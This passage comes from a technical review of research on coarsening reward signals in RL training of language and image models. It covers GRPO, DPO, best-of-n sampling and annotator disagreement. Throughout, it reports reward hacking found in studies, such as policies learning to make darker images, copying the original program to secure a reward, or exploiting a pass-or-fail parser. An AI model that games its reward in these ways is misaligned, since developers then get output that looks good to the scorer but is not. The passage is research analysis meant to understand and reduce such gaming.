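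Wang, Li and colleagues instead had a judge model compare every pair of images in a group of eight, and used each image's share of wins as its reward. The resulting image generator scored 69.5 on their benchmark, compared with 63.6 for the best one trained on single-image scores, and it avoided the oversaturated and dark images. The comparisons came from a different reward model than the single-image scores, so a better judge may explain part of the gain.

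Win rates also rank similar images instead of giving them the same score. If the judge puts eight nearly identical images in a consistent order, their advantages still run from −1.53 to +1.53. The method helps when a judge compares images more reliably than it scores them. But if the judge favors the darker of two otherwise equal images, the generator will still learn to make darker images.

*STAR-GRPO* (2026) reduces the influence of doubtful scores without creating ties. It assesses each response in two ways, uses the two assessments to estimate how reliable the score is, and shrinks the updates for unreliable groups. This avoids the abrupt change at the edge of a cluster. But it can detect only errors that affect the two assessments differently, and a preference for hedging might well affect both in the same way.

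Another approach is to train the reward model with an information bottleneck, which penalises it for keeping details of the prompt and response that it doesn't need to predict the label. This compresses the reward model's inputs, so unlike clustering it could also reduce overfitting. Viswanathan and colleagues prefer clustering because it works on any existing neural reward model without retraining. The two methods could be combined, since a reward model with a bottleneck still gives continuous scores that GRPO would magnify.

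### Mixed results from 2026

Several other papers from 2026 tested coarser rewards, usually as one component of a larger method. The most similar result comes from *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which are used to train other models. They limited the reward model's scores to between −3.5 and 3.5 and rounded them to one of 11 values. When they used raw scores instead, the average result fell from 34.5 to 32.3, which they attribute to reward hacking. Since they removed the limit and the rounding together, either change could have caused the drop.

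Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, compared tiered, continuous and pass-or-fail rewards for software agents. Under the first two, an agent clicking a button earns more for landing nearer the centre. Tiers gave the best results. Continuous rewards made the training updates 2.1 to 3.5 times as variable, and the researchers warn that eight or more tiers risk fitting noise. A program calculated these rewards from known answers, so the policy had no learned bias to exploit. The experiment supports merging scores into tiers to reduce random variation, which is a separate benefit from preventing reward hacking.

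*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a "dead zone" that sets near-zero scores to zero when training a coding agent. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 32.0% to 32.6%, but the share of problems solved in at least one of three attempts fell from 45.6% to 44.0%. Both measures improved, to 33.2% and 46.6%, only when the researchers also changed how they scaled the scores outside the dead zone.

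In *SAGA* (2026), a coarser reward made hacking worse. The researchers trained a small Danish language model with scores from a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. With graded scores, 99.5% of the model's output parsed successfully. When they replaced the grades with pass or fail, this fell to 69%, and the gap between the reward and a check with separate software exceeded the threshold they had set for detecting reward hacking. This was a single run on one language, but it contradicts the idea that a coarser reward is always harder to exploit.

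A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offers an explanation. When a reward gives different behaviours the same score, the policy can learn whichever is easiest. If a valid proof and a fabricated argument both earn a 1, training does not favour the proof. This is harmless for the Wimbledon question, because any winner is an acceptable answer. A pass-or-fail parser also gives clumsy sentences the same score as well-written ones, as long as they parse.

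## What is lost when distinctions are merged

If a pass-or-fail reward gives clumsy and well-written sentences the same score, adding more examples won't change that. Developers can recover other information lost in merging if they collect more labels or ask annotators a different question.

### How much each prompt matters

Training a policy involves trade-offs between prompts. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

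A developer can't tell from pairwise choices which trade-offs are worth making. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, policy A corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 to the developer, and policy B improves the style of two other answers, which is worth 0.2 for each answer. B wins two of the three comparisons even though A is worth far more to the developer.

No training method can always find the policy a developer prefers from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose two policies differ on only two prompts. The first policy gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one cares more about prompt 1 and the other about prompt 2, so they prefer different policies. Because they agree on every comparison, their datasets are identical, however many comparisons they collect. Any method that learns only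 from the comparisons must give both developers the same policy, so one of them will get the policy they like less.

The same proof works for graded comparisons if the two developers would also give the same grades. A correction worth 100 and one worth 10 might both count as "much better". Adding grades makes such cases rarer but can't eliminate them.

The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise. If annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the share of votes for a response indicates how strongly people prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum object that vote shares can badly misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The preferred response in each pair gets close to 100% of the vote, and collecting more votes would not change that.

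To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected more than 25,000 judgements. The payments were hypothetical, and annotators reported that each answer took about 6–10% longer than a plain choice. Whitfill and Slocum then compared ordinary DPO with a version that uses squared error to fit the reward gap between each pair of responses to the stated amount.

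Their first experiment recreated the situation in the proof. Annotators judged responses to three prompts, then said which of two policies they preferred overall, where the policies differed only on those prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the right policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on winners did so in 83.3%. Winners were therefore usually enough. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, but in those the amounts led to an acceptable choice 91.7% of the time and the winners 33.3%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because either choice was acceptable when the annotator liked both policies equally.)

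The evidence from full training runs is weaker. The policy trained with the stated amounts won 5.9% of comparisons on Arena Hard, against 3.8% for the one trained with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the two policies favoured the preferred response just over half the time, at 51.6% and 51.1%. The gap widened when each pair was weighted by its stated amount, with rates of 56.7% and 52.8%. The two methods also use different losses, so part of the improvement may not come from the extra information.

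Collecting more labels of which response won can't make up for this loss, but even a modest number of judgements about how strongly people prefer one response to another might. Whitfill and Slocum prove that stated preference strengths identify the best policy if they are accurate and cover every prompt and response. Developers could also ask people to compare two policies over a handful of prompts, as in the first experiment.

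### Differences among the best responses

Suppose a developer uses best-of-n sampling with a policy whose response quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table compares perfect scores with scores that are perfect except that the top fifth of all responses share one grade, so the developer has to choose among them at random.

| Responses generated | Expected quality, perfect scores | Expected quality, top fifth merged |
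|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.40 |

The average quality within the top fifth is 1.40, so the expected quality of the pick can't exceed that. With four responses, merging lowers the expected quality only a little, because usually at most one of them is in the top fifth. With 100 responses, merging lowers it by more than a standard deviation. Splitting the top fifth into two equal grades would raise the maximum to 1.75.

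The same ceiling limits what a response can gain from a scoring error. In the earlier example, a reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand. If the overrated responses are of average quality, best-of-1,000 sampling with raw scores picks one of them 63% of the time, and the expected quality is only 1.19. After merging, an overrated response is one of about 200 in the top grade, so the chance of picking one falls to 0.5% and the expected quality rises to 1.39. With only 100 responses, however, raw scores give an expected quality of 2.27. Merging is worthwhile here only if the developer generates more than about 800 responses.

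More labels on the same scale would show more reliably which responses belong in the top fifth, but not which of them is best. Direct comparisons between responses in the top grade would show which is best, since annotators often prefer one of two responses they rated equally.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost by merging distinctions in a reward with no errors to exploit. The model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The reward is the overlap between the drawn and correct boxes, calculated as their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The researchers trained one version on this overlap and two others on pass-or-fail rewards, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. They kept the other settings the same, and the training method for pass-or-fail rewards is a special case of the one for continuous rewards.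 The table gives the approximate share of images on which each version exceeded a given overlap.

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Each pass-or-fail reward worked as well as the continuous one up to its threshold and worse above it. Sampling more boxes per image during training didn't fix this, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one still earned the same reward. Using several thresholds would help. Ramasubramanian and colleagues treat a continuous reward as a set of pass-or-fail tests, one at each possible threshold, so a developer who can collect only yes-or-no labels could vary the threshold from one label to the next.

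A fine-grained reward is useful only if the training algorithm responds to it. In another of their experiments, a language model rewrote slow programs and earned a reward equal to the speedup. GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, taught it to copy the original program, which reliably earns a reward of 1. On average, even the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. The researchers' own method, which gives more weight to rare high rewards, averaged a speedup of 7.7 times under the same conditions.

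### Errors at the top of the scale

In these examples, the reward model either ranked the best responses correctly or gave them all the same grade. It can also rank them wrongly, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that over-optimisation comes mainly from this kind of error. They assume that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the reward model's scores have the same distribution, though possibly in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of responses with score u, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the trained policy's expected quality is

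quality = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 has 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. Errors in ranking the best responses therefore matter most as the penalty weakens. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the best responses, the policy did acceptably at first, but its win rate collapsed as it moved further from its starting point. When the reward model ranked only the top 10% of responses correctly, the win rate still came close to the best possible.

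The paper doesn't test merging, but we can use its model to compare merged grades with wrongly and correctly ordered ones. As the penalty weakens, expected quality rises to about 0.85 and then falls towards 0.80 if the order within the top fifth is reversed. If the top fifth share a grade instead, quality rises towards 0.90 and never falls. With the correct order, it approaches 1. Merging can therefore prevent the decline that a wrong order causes, but it gives up the last of the improvement when the order is right. Merging the top grades makes sense only if the reward model orders those responses no better than chance.

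The experiments in *Chasing the Tail* seem to favour finer distinctions. GPT-4.1 wrote a checklist of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and a policy earned reward for the criteria it met. Excellent and very good responses can easily tie on such a list, so GPT-4.1 also compared pairs of strong responses and added criteria meant to distinguish them. In one medical example, a new criterion about urgent imaging separated two answers that had tied.

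On health questions, policies trained with the original checklists won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model, while policies trained with checklists refined on several varied pairs of strong responses won 34.4%. In longer runs, performance peaked early and fell rapidly with the original checklists, but did not decline until late in training with the refined ones.

This is evidence against merging distinctions among strong responses, but besides breaking ties, the refinements replaced vague criteria and added penalties for mistakes. The accuracy figures don't separate these effects either. Accuracy on pairs of strong responses rose from 40.3% to 47.9%, but ties counted as errors, so the original checklists may have tied on many pairs and ordered few wrongly. The win rates may also favour policies trained on GPT-4.1's own criteria, because GPT-4.1 was the judge.

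More labels can correct a reward model's misranking of the best responses only if they cover responses of that quality. The initial policy rarely produces such responses, so Zhang and colleagues took theirs from stronger models. But adding 5,000 of them to the training data of an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model did not make it any better at guiding the policy. They note that other teams have succeeded with far larger datasets.

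### When every response gets the same grade

A policy trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the responses to it receive the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens more often as the policy's pass rate rises above 50%. For groups of eight responses, it happens about 1% of the time when each response has a 50% chance of passing, 43% when the chance is 90%, and 85% when it is 98%.

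Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a more general result about reward variance. This is the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for that prompt, taken over the responses the policy currently writes. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

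Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the reward model's own score, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if the responses the policy is likely to write receive almost the same score.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating scores from the public reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by shrinking the gaps between true rewards without changing their order.

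| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, dataset responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward with smaller gaps raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one trained reward model even worked better than the true reward. Across all the rewards tested, the increase in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models, and it could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

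Merging distinctions can raise or lower the variance of the reward. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 0.083, while a pass-or-fail reward with the cut in the middle has a variance of 0.25. If 98% of responses pass, the variance is only 0.02. A coarse reward therefore slows learning when most of the policy's responses fall on the same side of the cut. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can compensate when the scores differ only slightly, but not when they are all the same. Small gaps between scores don't affect best-of-n sampling, which needs only the correct order.

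*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a judge's score for a model's reasoning with whether the resulting plan works. It proves that if the judge gives every attempt in a group the same score, the ranking depends only on how likely each plan is to work. Training then rewards better reasoning only insofar as it makes the plan more likely to work.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared coarse rewards from AI judges (true-or-false verdicts) with finer ones (ratings from 0 to 10). Ratings reduced the number of tied responses in all eight settings and the number of uniform groups in seven. Policies trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the more capable judge but only three of the eight with the other. Breaking ties seems to help only when the judge can reliably tell the responses apart.

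If every response in a group passed, relabelling them on the same scale would just confirm that. Sampling more responses helps while some still fail. At a pass rate of 90%, all the responses get the same label in only 3% of groups of 32, compared with 43% of groups of eight. Once nearly everything passes, the developer needs harder prompts or finer grades. If the responses really are equally good, though, giving them the same label loses nothing and protects the policy from small biases in the scores.

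### Divided annotators

A developer who averages annotators' grades records a tie when everyone finds two responses equal, and also when half the annotators call response A much better and the other half call response B much better.

Annotators often disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined annotators' individual answers in two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Annotators disagreed about the better response, with at least one preference more than slight, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In a manual analysis, more than three-quarters of the disagreements reflected matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. Annotators who prefer different lengths can disagree without either being mistaken.

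Ordinary reward models don't identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained on aggregated ratings scored the two responses 1.57 apart on average when annotators agreed, 0.86 apart when most of them called the pair a tie, and 1.34 apart when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. The gap for disagreement is closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties, so a policy trained on these scores would learn to satisfy one side.

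Training on every annotator's label didn't solve this, because a single score can't represent a spread of opinion. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen pair of responses that annotators disagreed on as more divisive than a pair with high agreement, where guessing gives 50%. On MultiPref, ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored 44% to 46%, and the mean-and-variance model scored 61.5%. Both kinds of model were almost equally accurate at picking the preferred response.

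An earlier version of this method ignored ties and treated slight and strong preferences alike. It identified divided pairs only 54.9% of the time and picked the preferred response 53.3% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the new model. Merging the grades may explain part of the gap, but the earlier version also treated the two responses' scores as independent.

Pooling different kinds of annotators can hide disagreement between groups, even when the members of each group agree. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts label each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally. A majority vote of all four annotators would record these pairs as ties. The two groups' labels still produced the same ranking of the dataset's six language models, because the differences largely cancelled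 out in the averages. A reward model trains on individual pairs, so the cancellation may not protect it, but Jha didn't test this.

Collecting more labels of the same kind may not reveal what a tie means. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse pairs for which anonymous annotators must choose a winner and the votes split evenly. They assume that people who see no difference choose at random. Three very different situations then produce the same votes:

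| Cause of the even split | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | People choose "tie" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference is random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two groups with lasting preferences | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish lasting divisions between people, real ties, and random choices. Asking the same person twice identifies lasting divisions, and offering a tie option identifies real ties. A developer needs both to tell all three cases apart. They confirmed this only in simulations, with 512 forced choices per pair, up to 64 repeat answers, and up to 64 answers with a tie option. Real annotators may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make random choices look like lasting preferences.

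Linking a disagreement to particular groups requires more annotators, but *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 per item are usually enough and that, beyond some point, more labels don't make the result more reliable. Preference datasets often have far fewer, and some don't record who gave each answer. The public version of HelpSteer2 contains only aggregated scores, so Jha couldn't use it. Zhang and colleagues were able to study disagreements in HelpSteer2 because its creators still had the individual answers.
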